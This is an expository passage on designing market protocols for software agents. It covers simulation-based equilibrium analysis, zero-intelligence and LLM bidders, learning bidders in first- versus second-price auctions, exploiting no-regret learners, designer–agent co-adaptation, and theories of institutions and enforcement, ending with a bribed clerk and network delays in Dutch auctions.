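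Gatchel and Wellman reduce the amount of simulation needed by training one neural network to predict payoffs across a range of settings. They tested it on a simulated auction of advertising slots on a search page, where the seller sets a reserve and bidders can try to revise their bids after seeing the first round. Their model predicts what a strategy earns for a bidder with a particular value, whereas an earlier kind predicts the strategy's average earnings over all the values a bidder might have. Both were accurate within the range of reserves used in training, but only theirs remained accurate outside it. They could also use the model to construct new strategies without further simulation, by choosing among the existing ones according to the bidder's value, and some of these did better than the originals.

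With so many settings available, a program can also search for the best one. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, treat the problem as a two-stage game in which the designer chooses the rules and the participants then respond. An optimisation program proposes settings, and each proposal requires a new estimate of the participants' equilibrium.

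### Noisy payoffs and several equilibria

Chance can make the worse strategy look better in simulations. In the second-price auction above, bidding full value against a rival who does the same earns $16.7 on average, and bidding half of it earns $12.5. Profits vary widely between auctions, so if each strategy is simulated in 100 separate auctions, the $4.2 difference has a standard error of about $3.4. The analyst then has about a one in nine chance of ranking the worse strategy first. Testing both strategies on the same 100 pairs of values reduces the standard error to about $0.9, because much of the variation affects both profits equally and cancels out in the difference.

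In the supply-chain game, customer demand was the main source of luck, and researchers subtracted its estimated effect from each agent's profit. Simulations were also slow. Jordan and colleagues studied six programs from the 2005 competition, which could be assigned to the game's players in 462 combinations. They cut these to 56 by pairing the players and giving both members of a pair the same program. They still used 2,110 valid games, with at least 28 for each combination, and each game took more than seven hours of processor time. Pairing players assumes that profits change smoothly with the number of players using a program, which they hadn't checked for this game.

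Error bounds can show whether payoffs estimated from simulation are accurate enough to identify an approximate equilibrium. If every estimated payoff is within $1 of the true one, then the estimated gain from switching strategy is within $2 of the true gain. An agent in an apparent equilibrium could therefore gain at most $2 by switching. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, 2021) develops guarantees of this kind for equilibria learned from samples and applies them to protocol design. The guarantees cover only the simulated strategies and don't account for differences between the simulator and the real market.

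The empirical game may also have several equilibria, as the supply-chain game did with a blocking agent. *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies* (2012) scores each design by its average value over a set of estimated equilibria. This is better than reporting whichever equilibrium the search found first, but an average treats all the equilibria as equally likely, and the set depends on where the search began. A designer who also reports the lowest and highest values can see whether the ranking of two protocols depends on which equilibrium is used.

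### Traders that bid at random

Another way to test a protocol is to use the simplest possible agents, so that any efficiency must come largely from the rules. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, using a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can call out new bids and offers at any time. Their programs chose prices at random, with no memory and no attempt to make a profit. One version let them trade at a loss, and a second prevented this by stopping buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost.

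The experiment compared human and random traders in five markets with different values and costs. Human traders realised between 90% and 100% of the possible gain, random traders that could not make a loss between 97% and 99.9%, and unrestricted random traders between 49% and 90%. Traders apparently needed very little intelligence for the market to be efficient.

We can apply the same test to the earlier bargaining protocols, with one buyer and one seller whose value and cost are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To test the split-the-difference double auction, we have the buyer bid a random amount between 0 and its value, and the seller ask a random amount between its cost and 1. In a single attempt, they realise about 23% of the possible gain. If the seller instead names one random price above its cost and the buyer accepts any price below its value, they realise 67%.

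| Protocol | Linear or optimal strategies | Random prices without losses |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction, one attempt | 84% | 23% |
| Seller names a price | 75% | 67% |

The ranking reverses when traders bid at random. The double auction is better for traders who can find its linear equilibrium, but bad bids reduce its performance more because both prices have to be right. If the random traders could repeat it without penalty until they agreed, they would eventually make every worthwhile trade. This helps explain Gode and Sunder's result, since a continuous auction gives traders many chances to correct a bad price.

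Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten criticised the conclusion in 1997, showing that the average price among random traders comes close to the predicted price only when supply and demand have a suitable shape, such as being roughly symmetrical, and can be far off in other markets. High efficiency therefore doesn't imply that prices are right, and the simplest traders are a poor guide to how a market divides its gains. Cliff and Bruten proposed slightly more capable traders that adjust their profit margins.

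Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a discipline that the market imposes. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat later argued that it is an assumption about the traders, because refusing a bad deal is already a form of rational behaviour. The ban has a large effect on the results, raising efficiency in the hardest market from 49% to 98%.

### Language models as simulated participants

An analyst can also describe the rules to a language model and ask it to bid, without writing or training a strategy. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models for under $400. In first-price auctions, the models bid much as risk-averse people would. They came closer to the theory in auctions with an obviously dominant strategy. When an item was worth the same unknown amount to everyone, the winners tended to overpay, as human bidders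 do.

These results make language models useful for rehearsing an experiment, but it is less clear that they can replace one. The models' training data probably include descriptions of the auction experiments they appear to reproduce, so their agreement with those experiments is weak evidence that they would predict human behaviour under a new protocol. Translating the prompt or changing the currency made little difference to the bids, but explaining how to reason about deviations from an equilibrium moved them much closer to the theory. An analyst can therefore get quite different behaviour from the same model by changing the prompt, and has to justify that choice just as an economist has to justify the choice of equilibrium. *LLM Rationalis?* had already found that models and people negotiate differently.

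The problem changes when the real participants will also be language models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents search for businesses and negotiate with the businesses' agents. They tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when the search showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

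A market designer could respond by collecting offers for a fixed time before showing them to customers' agents. This looks sensible for the models tested, but a later model that compares offers properly may not need the delay, so the designer would have to repeat the test when firms change their models. People shopping for themselves might not need the delay either.

### Estimating the long-term effect of a rule change

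A designer can try a new protocol on some real agents, keep the old one for the rest, and then use an equilibrium model to account for how the agents will continue to adapt, as Toulis and Parkes do. The long-term effect they estimate is the share of agents that would be truthful in the final round under the new protocol, minus the share that would be truthful under the old one.

The analyst has to infer truthfulness from the agents' reports, which requires knowing how often honest and dishonest agents send each kind of report. Suppose a hospital in a kidney exchange submits a report that an honest hospital would send 60% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time. If the analyst starts out thinking honesty and dishonesty are equally likely, the report raises the probability of honesty to 75%. If the analyst starts from an equilibrium model's prediction instead, the probability is about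 96% when the model predicts that 90% of hospitals will be honest, and 25% when it predicts that 10% will be.

The analyst must also estimate what would happen if everyone used the same protocol. A simple method is to assume that the agents in the other group would behave like those observed. If 2 out of 10 hospitals are honest, the estimate for all 20 is 4. But a hospital's reason to hide patients may depend on how many other hospitals are hiding theirs, so the honest share could change when all 20 use the protocol. Toulis and Parkes use the equilibrium model to account for this change.

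They assume that agents' behaviour under one protocol reveals nothing about their behaviour under the other, except through the model. This would be wrong if some hospitals are honest out of habit, whatever the rules. Early reports can correct a mistake in the equilibrium model only if honest and dishonest reports differ enough. If both kinds of hospital send the same reports, the data do not change the model's prediction.

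## What happens when agents and rules keep adapting to each other?

Search engines auction the advertising space beside their results, and advertisers can change their bids at any time. In 2002, Overture, which Yahoo later bought, ran these auctions under a first-price rule. It listed ads in order of their bids, and advertisers paid the amount they had bid for each click. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why bids keep changing under this rule.

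Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and the lowest allowed bid is 5 cents. If the first advertiser bids 60 cents, the second bids 61 and takes the top position. The first cannot profitably outbid it, so it drops to 5 cents and keeps the lower position for less. The second then lowers its bid to 6 cents, which is enough to stay on top. They outbid each other a penny at a time until the second reaches 61 cents again, and the cycle starts over.

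Overture offered software that automatically adjusted bids in this way. In its records of 1,000 leading keyword markets for the year to June 2003, bids climb gradually and then fall suddenly, for most keywords and most of the time. If there were only one position to sell and the price stayed at each step for the same length of time, the seller in the example would earn 32.5 cents per click, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction with honest bids. The cycle also reduces efficiency, because the advertiser who values the top position most holds it only about half the time.

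When several positions are for sale, a second-price rule no longer makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the next one 77.7, and each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click. An advertiser who values a click at $1 faces bids of 90 cents and 10 cents. If it bids $1, it wins the top position and makes $10, but if it bids 80 cents, it takes the second position and makes $69.93. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which belongs to the same family as the protocol for the bridge, removes this incentive to underbid by charging each advertiser for the value that others lose because it takes part. If the other two bids are honest, the advertiser would pay $27.84 for the top position and keep $72.16, more than it could make in second place.

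Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned under this rule. They took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value for a click and assumed it would bid that value, rather than applying the new rule to the old bids. On average across all keywords, the new rule would have earned 34% less than the old one. For keywords that averaged at least ten bidders, it would have earned 7% more, or 9% more if keywords are weighted by clicks. If advertisers would bid their true values, these figures may understate revenue under the new rule, because an advertiser's value may be higher than its highest bid. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the first-price rule reduced Overture's revenue on keywords with many bidders, but this is unproven for other keywords.

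The search engines did change their rules, but to versions of the second-price auction. For twelve days in 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. On both sites, the same ad typically stayed on top for only 14 minutes. They could no longer see the bids, so they could not confirm that advertisers were still cycling, but changes in advertisers' values are unlikely to explain such frequent turnover. Display advertising later moved the other way, from second-price to first-price auctions, and by then programs that learn from experience were placing many of the bids.

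### Programs that learn to bid low

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested how such programs respond to the two rules. Two bidders compete in a million auctions for an item always worth 1 to each. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a single auction, both bid 0.95 in equilibrium under either rule, so the theory predicts the same revenue.

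The bidders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with one number per bid, *Q*(*b*), which estimates the present and future profit from bidding *b*. It usually chooses the bid with the highest number and occasionally tries another at random. After earning a profit *r* from a bid, it updates that bid's entry:

new *Q*(*b*) = 0.95 × old *Q*(*b*) + 0.05 × (*r* + 0.99 × the highest *Q* in the table).

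The factor 0.99 is the weight on future profit. All entries start above any profit the program could make, so that it tries every bid before settling on one.

Across 1,000 runs, the second-price auction earned 0.95 on average and the first-price auction earned 0.24. The programs could not communicate, and their only memory of past auctions was the table. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept a little random exploration going for 100 million auctions, the first-price bidders moved among several low bids without settling on one.

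The table explains how they return to low bids. Suppose both programs bid 0.20 and each wins half the time, for an average profit of 0.40. One tries 0.25, wins every time and makes 0.75. The other starts losing and searches for a better bid. If it also bids 0.25, each averages only 0.375. The program that moved first still has a high estimate for 0.20 from earlier, so it returns to that bid, and the other may follow.

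In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which makes it likely that the two will next meet at a low bid. In a second-price auction, lowering a winning bid saves nothing. The experiments suggest that this difference explains the second-price rule's higher revenue better than the rule's dominant strategy does. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tried prices that were a weighted average of the two bids. None of these rules has a dominant strategy, yet the programs still bid competitively when most of the weight was on the losing bid.

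Most of the difference disappeared after a small change to the protocol, in which the seller tells each bidder after the auction what bid it would have needed to win. The programs can then update every entry in the table. A program whose rival bids 0.25 lowers its estimate of the payoff from going back to 0.20, because that bid would have lost. With this change, revenue in the first-price auction rose close to the competitive level. Google began to give bidders this information when it switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

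Later work reproduced the low bids but found that they depend heavily on the programs' settings. In the simulations of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Q-learners that started with zeros in their tables and kept exploring reached the equilibrium. Putting less weight on future profit also brought bids closer to it. When a Q-learner faced a program using Exp3, a common no-regret method, both reached equilibrium, as did most other mixed pairs. Advertisers who choose their software separately may therefore avoid the low bids that two identical programs can produce.

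The same study found another reason why revenue might differ between the two rules. Many advertising firms maximise profit per dollar spent rather than total profit. Even in equilibrium, such bidders pay less in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, especially when there are few of them. So a fall in revenue after a seller adopts the first-price rule doesn't show that the bidding programs are colluding.

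Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, varied ten features of the auction and the Q-learners at once, in 1,024 trials of 100,000 auctions each. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21%. These averages include many settings unlike those of Banchio and Skrzypacz. For example, half of the trials had a reserve price of 0.5, and in half the programs gave no weight to future rewards. Rawat's estimates imply that first-price auctions earned about 0.05 more than second-price auctions when the programs gave future rewards no weight, and about 0.04 less when they gave them heavy weight. The gap of 0.71 in the earlier experiment is therefore real but specific to particular programs.

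The ranking changed again with other kinds of bidding software. Second-price auctions earned more when Rawat used contextual bandits, which are learning programs that use information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more when the bidders used budget pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions by raising or lowering all bids together. Pacing is the dominant method on large advertising platforms, according to Rawat, so the pacing results are probably a better guide to those platforms than the Q-learning results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widespread among firms that set prices by algorithm.

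Some theory suggests why the weight on the future matters. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study two sellers who repeatedly set prices. They prove that prices end up close to the competitive level when both sellers use programs that learn to avoid any action that has almost always earned less than some other action. A Q-learner isn't of this type, because it may give up profit now to avoid a price war later. The theorem does cover mean-based learners, which stop using an action once its average past payoff is clearly lower than another's. These include multiplicative weights and Exp3, two standard no-regret methods. But having no regret isn't enough to rule out high prices, since Nisan and Zerah construct other no-regret programs that keep prices far above the competitive level.

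### A seller who knows how the buyer learns

A seller who knows that a buyer uses a mean-based learner can exploit the learner. Suppose an item is worth 4 or 8 to the buyer, with equal probability in each auction. A seller who announces a fixed price can earn 4 per auction on average, either by charging 4 and always selling or by charging 8 and selling half the time.

The buyer's program has to decide whether to enter each auction before it sees the price. It keeps separate records for the two values, and enters as long as entering has not lost money on average so far. The seller gives the item away in the first 600 auctions and charges 16 in the next 600. With each value occurring half the time, the program's records develop as follows:

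| Value of the item | Profit while it is free | Loss per auction at 16 | Paid auctions before it stops | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 12 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 8 | 300 | 4,800 |

The seller collects 6,400, or 5.33 per auction out of a possible gain of 6. The buyer gains nothing but has no regret, because for each value, neither always entering nor never entering would have earned it more than zero. If the seller gives the item away 900 times and charges 32 in each of the last 300 auctions, revenue rises to 5.71 per auction.

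"Selling to a No-Regret Buyer" (Braverman et al., 2018) proves that a seller can collect almost the whole gain from any mean-based learner. The scheme relies on the buyer sometimes bidding more than the item is worth, as the program above does when it enters at a price of 16. If the seller is limited to ordinary auctions in which nobody benefits from overbidding, it can still gain by starting with a high reserve price and lowering it over time, but it may collect much less.

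The maker of the buyer's agent can easily defeat the scheme in the example. A program that stops entering after its first loss for each value would pay 16 at most twice, so the seller would earn at most 32 from 1,200 auctions. The seller would earn far more by returning to a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret learner against which the seller earns the most by setting the best fixed price. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls a bidding program strategically robust if a seller cannot exploit it to earn more per auction than the best one-off protocol. An agent maker should therefore look for this property as well as low regret.

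This kind of exploitation lasts only until the agent maker notices it. If a buyer switches to a robust program, the seller has a reason to change the rules again.

### Where adaptation can stop

When agents and rules keep adapting to each other, the process could lead to three outcomes. The designer may commit to the rule that works best once agents have responded to it. The designer and the agents may reach a mutual best reply, where neither side would gain by changing alone. Or they may keep cycling through the same rules and behaviours. A small example shows that these outcomes can all be different.

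The operator of an online market can choose from three rules. It can check every claim the sellers' programs make about quality, publish the claims unchecked, or forbid claims and sell everything at a fixed price. The makers of these programs can have them make honest claims, exaggerated claims or none. The table shows the operator's monthly profit in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Honest claims | Exaggerated claims | No claims |
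|---|---|---|---|
| Check the claims | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Publish them unchecked | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed price | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Honest programs earn their owners the most if the operator checks claims, and exaggerating programs earn the most if it doesn't. If the price is fixed, owners do best with programs that spend no time preparing claims.

An operator that can commit to a rule will check claims, because this earns a profit of 6 after the programs have adapted, while the other two rules earn 3 and 4. But this outcome is not a mutual best reply, because once the claims are honest, the operator could earn 8 by no longer paying for checks.

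The only mutual best reply is the fixed price with no claims, which earns the operator 4. No maker gains by adding claims that customers will never see, and offering to check claims that nobody makes doesn't help the operator. If the operator started here and tried checking for a month, its profit would fall from 4 to 2, and would reach 6 only after the makers rebuilt their programs.

If the operator instead starts out checking, the makers start out honest, and the two sides take turns reacting, they enter a cycle. The operator stops checking and earns 8. The makers then start exaggerating, and the operator's profit falls to 3. The operator starts checking again and earns 5, then the makers go back to making honest claims and the operator earns 6. If each stage lasts equally long, the operator earns 5.5 on average.

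The operator's average earnings depend on how quickly each side reacts. If the makers react at once and the operator is slow, the market is nearly always at 6 or 3, and the operator averages 4.5. If the operator reacts at once and the makers are slow, it averages 6.5, more than it could earn by commitment. Like the seller who gave items away, it profits from agents that respond to past rules without expecting the next change.

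Learning programs can also settle into stable behaviour that isn't a mutual best reply. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs to set prices and calculated that, in all but one pair, at least one program could do better against its partner by changing its strategy. Yet when the experimenters forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, 98% of the pairs returned to their previous price or repeating pattern of prices. An evaluator who sees stable behaviour therefore needs to check whether an agent could gain by changing.

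### Evolving rules and traders together

A designer can also search for rules and agents together. Evolutionary methods do this by testing a population of candidates, keeping the better ones, and varying or combining them to produce the next population. Much of this research was on double auctions with many traders.

Dave Cliff described a range of auctions with a single number, the probability that the next offer comes from a seller. At 0, only buyers make offers, and at 1, only sellers do. His search adjusted this number and the trading programs' settings together. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us About Effective Auction*, report that the value he found corresponded to a new kind of auction in which prices settled faster. Steve Phelps and colleagues evolved the formula that sets the price when a bid and an asking price match. They judged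 each formula by the market's efficiency and by how much power individual traders had over prices.

These searches can find rules that a person would not think to try, but only within limits people have set. Niu and colleagues point out that researchers supplied the original rules or the range of settings, and that the result may depend on the quality of the starting candidates, as they had seen in their own experiments.

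What the search rewards matters as much as where it starts. If it scores traders by how well the whole market works, it will select traders that suit the designer, and their owners may be able to earn more with different ones. The resulting rule would then perform worse in an open market than it did in the search. Scoring each trader by its own profit avoids this problem, but the search may then cycle instead of improving.

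### A competition between markets

In July 2007, Niu and colleagues ran a competition in which the organisers supplied the traders and the entrants wrote the rules of competing markets, a reversal of the usual roles. Each market decided which offers to accept, when and how to match them, what price to set and what fees to charge. It could change its fees and other policies during the game, while the traders learned which market gave them the most profit.

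A market's daily score was the average of its share of the markets' total profit, its share of the traders, and the proportion of offers it matched. An entry called IAMwildCAT won. The organisers could run only two games in the three days of the competition, and some teams missed parts of them, so the organisers later ran ten more with the eight entries they had. Each game had 400 traders using four known strategies and lasted 500 trading days. IAMwildCAT won again, with 240 points to the runner-up's 209.

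Some of the rules drove traders away. An entry called PersianCat took all the profit that traders made relative to their offers, and those with the best prospects of a deal soon left. Another, Mertacor, arranged extra trades between poorly suited partners to raise its proportion of matched offers. This reduced the gains of the traders it needed most, and they left as well.

The organisers then let the markets compete in pairs. For three of the entries, the table gives the average daily score of the market named in each row.

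| | Against IAMwildCAT | Against PSUCAT | Against PersianCat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMwildCAT | | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| PSUCAT | 0.57 | | 0.74 |
| PersianCat | 0.62 | 0.52 | |

IAMwildCAT beat PSUCAT, PSUCAT beat PersianCat, and PersianCat, which had come sixth in the competition, beat IAMwildCAT. A designer who always copied the market that beat the current one could cycle through these three indefinitely. However, PersianCat's lead over IAMwildCAT was only 0.01, which may be due to chance. PersianCat won the following year's competition, though the organisers did not know how much its designers had changed it by then.

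MetroCat, a fairly simple market written by the organisers, beat every entry in these paired games. It accepted an offer only if the offer was likely to find a match, based on past trading. Traders with poor prospects could stay and count towards its share of traders, but their rejected offers did not lower its matching score. This worked well under the competition's criteria, which did not include efficiency. A public authority that wanted to maximise the gains from trade would have to score the markets differently, and might choose another one.

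We also learn little from the experiments about how the people who build the traders would respond to a market's rules. The traders could move between markets and adjust their offers, but nobody could write a new trading strategy to exploit those rules, so the market designers could adapt much more freely than the agents.

### Designers that learn while agents re-learn

In two-level learning, the designer also uses a learning program. At the inner level, agents learn how to act under the current rules, and at the outer level, the designer's program adjusts those rules based on the results. A well-known example is the AI Economist, which Salesforce researchers presented in 2020. Simulated workers learned how to earn money under an income tax, while a planner learned to set tax rates that balanced productivity against equality.

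The result depends on whether the outer program accounts for how agents will respond to a new rule. In the online market example, a program that treats current behaviour as fixed will drop the checks as soon as the claims are honest. Stackelberg methods, named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first, treat the designer as a leader and the agents as followers. They score a rule by what happens after the agents have responded. A program using such a method would compare 6, 3 and 4 and choose to check the claims.

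To save computation, the designer's program can change the rules a little at a time and let the agents continue from what they already know. It must change the rules slowly enough for the agents to keep up, or it will measure their behaviour while they are still adjusting.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, developed a method for a designer who can observe what agents do but not what they want. The designer's program repeats four steps:

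1. It sets the rule's adjustable parameters.
2. It observes the agents' equilibrium strategies.
3. It calculates how far these strategies are from being consistent with the largest possible total utility for the group.
4. It compares small random changes to the parameters and moves in the direction that reduces this gap.

The third step uses revealed preference, a technique that economists developed to test whether a consumer's purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function. Here, the program tests whether any set of utility functions could make the observed strategies the best for the group, given the limits on what each agent could do. If so, the gap is zero. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that under certain conditions the procedure converges to rules whose equilibrium is best for the group. They also adapt the procedure to a designer who sees only a limited number of the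 agents' actions.

The method requires much less information than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule and no payments between agents. But it assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium after every adjustment. The display advertisers needed ten weeks or more to adjust to a single rule change, and nearly all the Q-learning pricing programs settled on strategies that weren't an equilibrium. With agents like these, the designer's program could treat a temporary effect as an improvement and move the parameters in the wrong direction.

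If the designer's program keeps learning in a real market, the agent makers also have a reason to study how it learns. They could accept lower profits for a while to steer it towards rules that favour them, as the seller did when it gave away 600 items to train the buyer.

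## Can the rules be separated from the behaviour?

The formula for a protocol's value separates the rules from the agents' strategies, as Smith's scheme does. Both assume that the written rules will be in force whatever the agents do, but some rules never are. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. When ten ministers proposed to repeal it in 2010, nobody had tried to apply it for a long time, and the statute alone would have been a poor guide to what French women wore.

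### Rules or stable behaviour?

The economist Douglass North called institutions the rules of the game of a society. Others, such as the game theorist Andrew Schotter, identify an institution with a regular pattern of behaviour in equilibrium. The two views differ on what the institution is on American highways where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and many drivers go at up to 75. Hindriks and Guala suggest a rough explanation of this behaviour, in which the police fine everyone who goes faster than 75, some of those close to 75, and nobody below 70. Drivers therefore have a reason to stay under about 75, and the police have a reason to leave them alone. If the state lowered the official limit to 60, the effect would depend on whether the police also lowered the speed at which they start fining drivers.

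Hindriks and Guala consider both views incomplete. In their main example, two farmers want to use the same field. If both use it, they fight and get nothing. If only one uses it, that farmer gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets 1. Suppose they follow the rule that whoever arrived first uses the field. They never fight, and if each is first half the time, each gets 1.5 on average. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, so the rule describes an equilibrium. Hindriks and Guala call an institution a "rule in equilibrium", meaning a rule that people can state and that also describes a stable way of behaving. They require that people can state the rule because some butterflies settle disputes over patches of sunlight in the same way, with the resident nearly always winning, but cannot state their rule or switch to another.

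The farmers' rule does not limit what they can do, since either could still walk onto the field. It is part of the strategies *s*, so a designer would be wrong to write it into the outcome rule *h*. A newcomer who didn't know the custom could start a fight even though the formal rules hadn't changed.

Hodgson (2015) objected in *On defining institutions* that a definition should not rest on the results of behaviour. A bird sitting on a branch is still a bird, and a firm still exists when its workers are on holiday. In his view, institutions are systems of rules, and equilibria are possible results of those rules. But he also requires that a community actually or potentially use the rules, so a declaration by some authority is not enough. Checking whether a rule meets this condition still requires looking at how people behave.

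Masahiko Aoki, an economist whose work Hindriks and Guala had built on, broadly supported them in *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?* (2015). He sees rules as verbal summaries of an equilibrium, which help people form shared beliefs about how others will act. Binmore argued in *Institutions, rules and equilibria* (2015) that the equilibrium theory is the fundamental one. This view need not conflict with his and Vulkan's advice to keep protocols and agents separate, because a company's computers can enforce a protocol in a way that nobody enforces a custom.

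The philosopher John Searle disagreed more deeply, distinguishing regulative rules from constitutive ones. Regulative rules, such as "drive on the right", govern something people could do anyway. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C" and make new kinds of action possible. A sheet of paper with the number 14 on it counts as a bid only because the buyer's rules make it one. Hindriks and Guala claim that constitutive rules are just regulative rules with a name added. They take the rule that the first person to occupy land has the right to use it, and split it in two: the land is the property of whoever occupies it first, and whoever has property in land has the right to use it. People could drop the word "property" and behave as before.

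Searle replied that the farmers' strategies specify when to use the field and when to stay off it, but contain no rights, so the reduction leaves out what it was meant to explain. Rights and promises also give people reasons to act against their own wishes. In *Understanding institutions* (2015), Hindriks and Guala answer that their account must be compatible with different theories of how people override selfish desires. The disagreement matters for the behavioural assumption because people who keep promises out of duty need less policing than programs that maximise a client's profit.

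Hodgson's definition is more practical for protocol design. A designer has to describe rules that nobody has used yet, and the double auction would be many institutions if each of its equilibria counted as a separate institution. But the equilibrium theorists are right that describing rules does not put them into force.

### The legal game and the true game

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) explained the gap between written and effective rules in terms of strategies. The rules define which strategies are legal, but agents may also be able to use illegal ones. Hurwicz calls the game that includes every feasible strategy, legal or illegal, the true game. He rejects the claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. In such an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to another legal strategy, but an agent may still gain by switching to an illegal one.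 Somebody also has to carry out the rules. A pension law, for instance, needs officials to check claims and collect the money.

In Myerson's chess example, from *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009), either player could grab the other's king at any moment, but doing so would damage their own reputation outside the game. Hurwicz's strictest test of enforcement requires that, for every illegal strategy, an agent has a legal one that is better whatever the others do. Under Myerson's weaker test, the rules are enforceable if, for every agent, every feasible illegal strategy and every combination of legal strategies by the others, some legal strategy gives that agent a higher payoff. Each agent then obeys the rules as long as it expects the others to.

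Many sets of rules can pass this test in the same true game. Myerson points out that anyone could write a rival to the American constitution, but people would punish those who acted on it because they expect each other to uphold the existing one. Choosing among sets of rules is therefore also a problem of equilibrium selection.

### A clerk who takes bribes

In the purchasing example, Ash and Birch both bid 14 in equilibrium, and a fair coin decides which of them gets the job. Suppose a clerk tosses the coin in private and announces the result. The earlier analysis left the clerk out because it assumed a fair toss. But Birch's average profit would rise from 2 to 4 if it were sure to win, so it would pay the clerk up to 2 to name it the winner regardless of the toss. Ash's would rise from 5 to 10, so it would pay up to 5. The table shows average profits after any bribe.

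| What the clerk does | Who gets the job | Ash's profit | Birch's profit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the true result | Each firm half the time | 5 | 2 | 85% |
| Takes a bribe of 1 from Birch | Birch | 0 | 3 | 70% |
| Takes a bribe of 3 from Ash | Ash | 7 | 0 | 100% |

The written rules, the bids and the price are the same in every row. Ash's bribe even raises efficiency, because it has the same effect as the rule the buyer had considered, under which Ash wins every tie. The buyer pays 14 in each case, so it has little reason to watch the clerk. The losing firm has more reason to, but a single lost toss proves nothing. If Ash lost ten ties in a row, it would have good reason to be suspicious, since a fair coin would produce that result only about once in a thousand times.

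Myerson describes a condition for honesty from work by Gary Becker and George Stigler in 1974. Officials who care only about their average gain stay honest if the reward they would lose when caught is at least the profit from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If one false announcement in ten comes to light, the clerk must stand to lose 20 to refuse 2 from Birch, and 50 to refuse 5 from Ash. The whole job produces a gain of at most 20, so a reward this large would make no sense for a single auction, but the prospect of keeping a well-paid post could protect many auctions.

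The clerk could instead deposit 50 with the buyer and get it back on retirement. But then the buyer could gain 50 by falsely accusing the clerk. Myerson finds that rulers who charge for high offices face the same temptation, because they can convict an official and sell the office again. His remedy is for the ruler to judge officials in front of people whose trust the ruler needs.

The mere possibility of a bribe can also change what the agents do. Suppose the mediator in Myerson's earlier example might secretly sell the buyer's report to the seller. Under the best plan, a buyer with a value of $100 who reports it honestly earns $33 on average if the mediator keeps the report secret. If the mediator leaks it, the buyer earns only $17, because a seller with a value of $0 will then claim $80 to get a higher price. By claiming $20, the buyer earns $33 in either case, so even a slight suspicion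 makes lying the better choice. If every buyer does this, the traders realise 71% of the possible gain instead of 95%, even if the mediator never takes a bribe.

### Who guards the guardians?

The buyer could hire an inspector to watch the clerk, but the firms could bribe the inspector too. Hurwicz took the title of his lecture from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require an infinite number of them.

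Hurwicz describes several solutions to the problem of who guards the guards. A device can enforce some rules without a human guard, for example by slashing the tyres of any car that tries to leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to restrain others. Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. Three guards can also watch each other in a circle, where the first guards the treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle works only if being watched keeps a guard honest, and it fails if all three agree to share the treasure.

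Whether these methods work depends on the people involved. Hurwicz gives Prohibition as an example of a rule that nobody ever enforced effectively. In the purchasing example, an easy solution is for the clerk to toss the coin in front of both firms, because each has a reason to expose a toss that unfairly favours the other.

### A Dutch auction on a slow network

A program that runs an auction can automatically reject any bid the rules don't allow. But the auction it runs may differ from the one the designer analysed, even if nobody cheats.

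In a Dutch auction held in a room, everyone hears each price at the same time. On a computer network, some bidders may receive it later than others. Binmore and Vulkan credit Juan Rodríguez and colleagues with first reporting this problem, which Rodríguez's team encountered while building an electronic version of a Spanish fish market. Binmore and Vulkan warn that such delays can make arbitrage possible.

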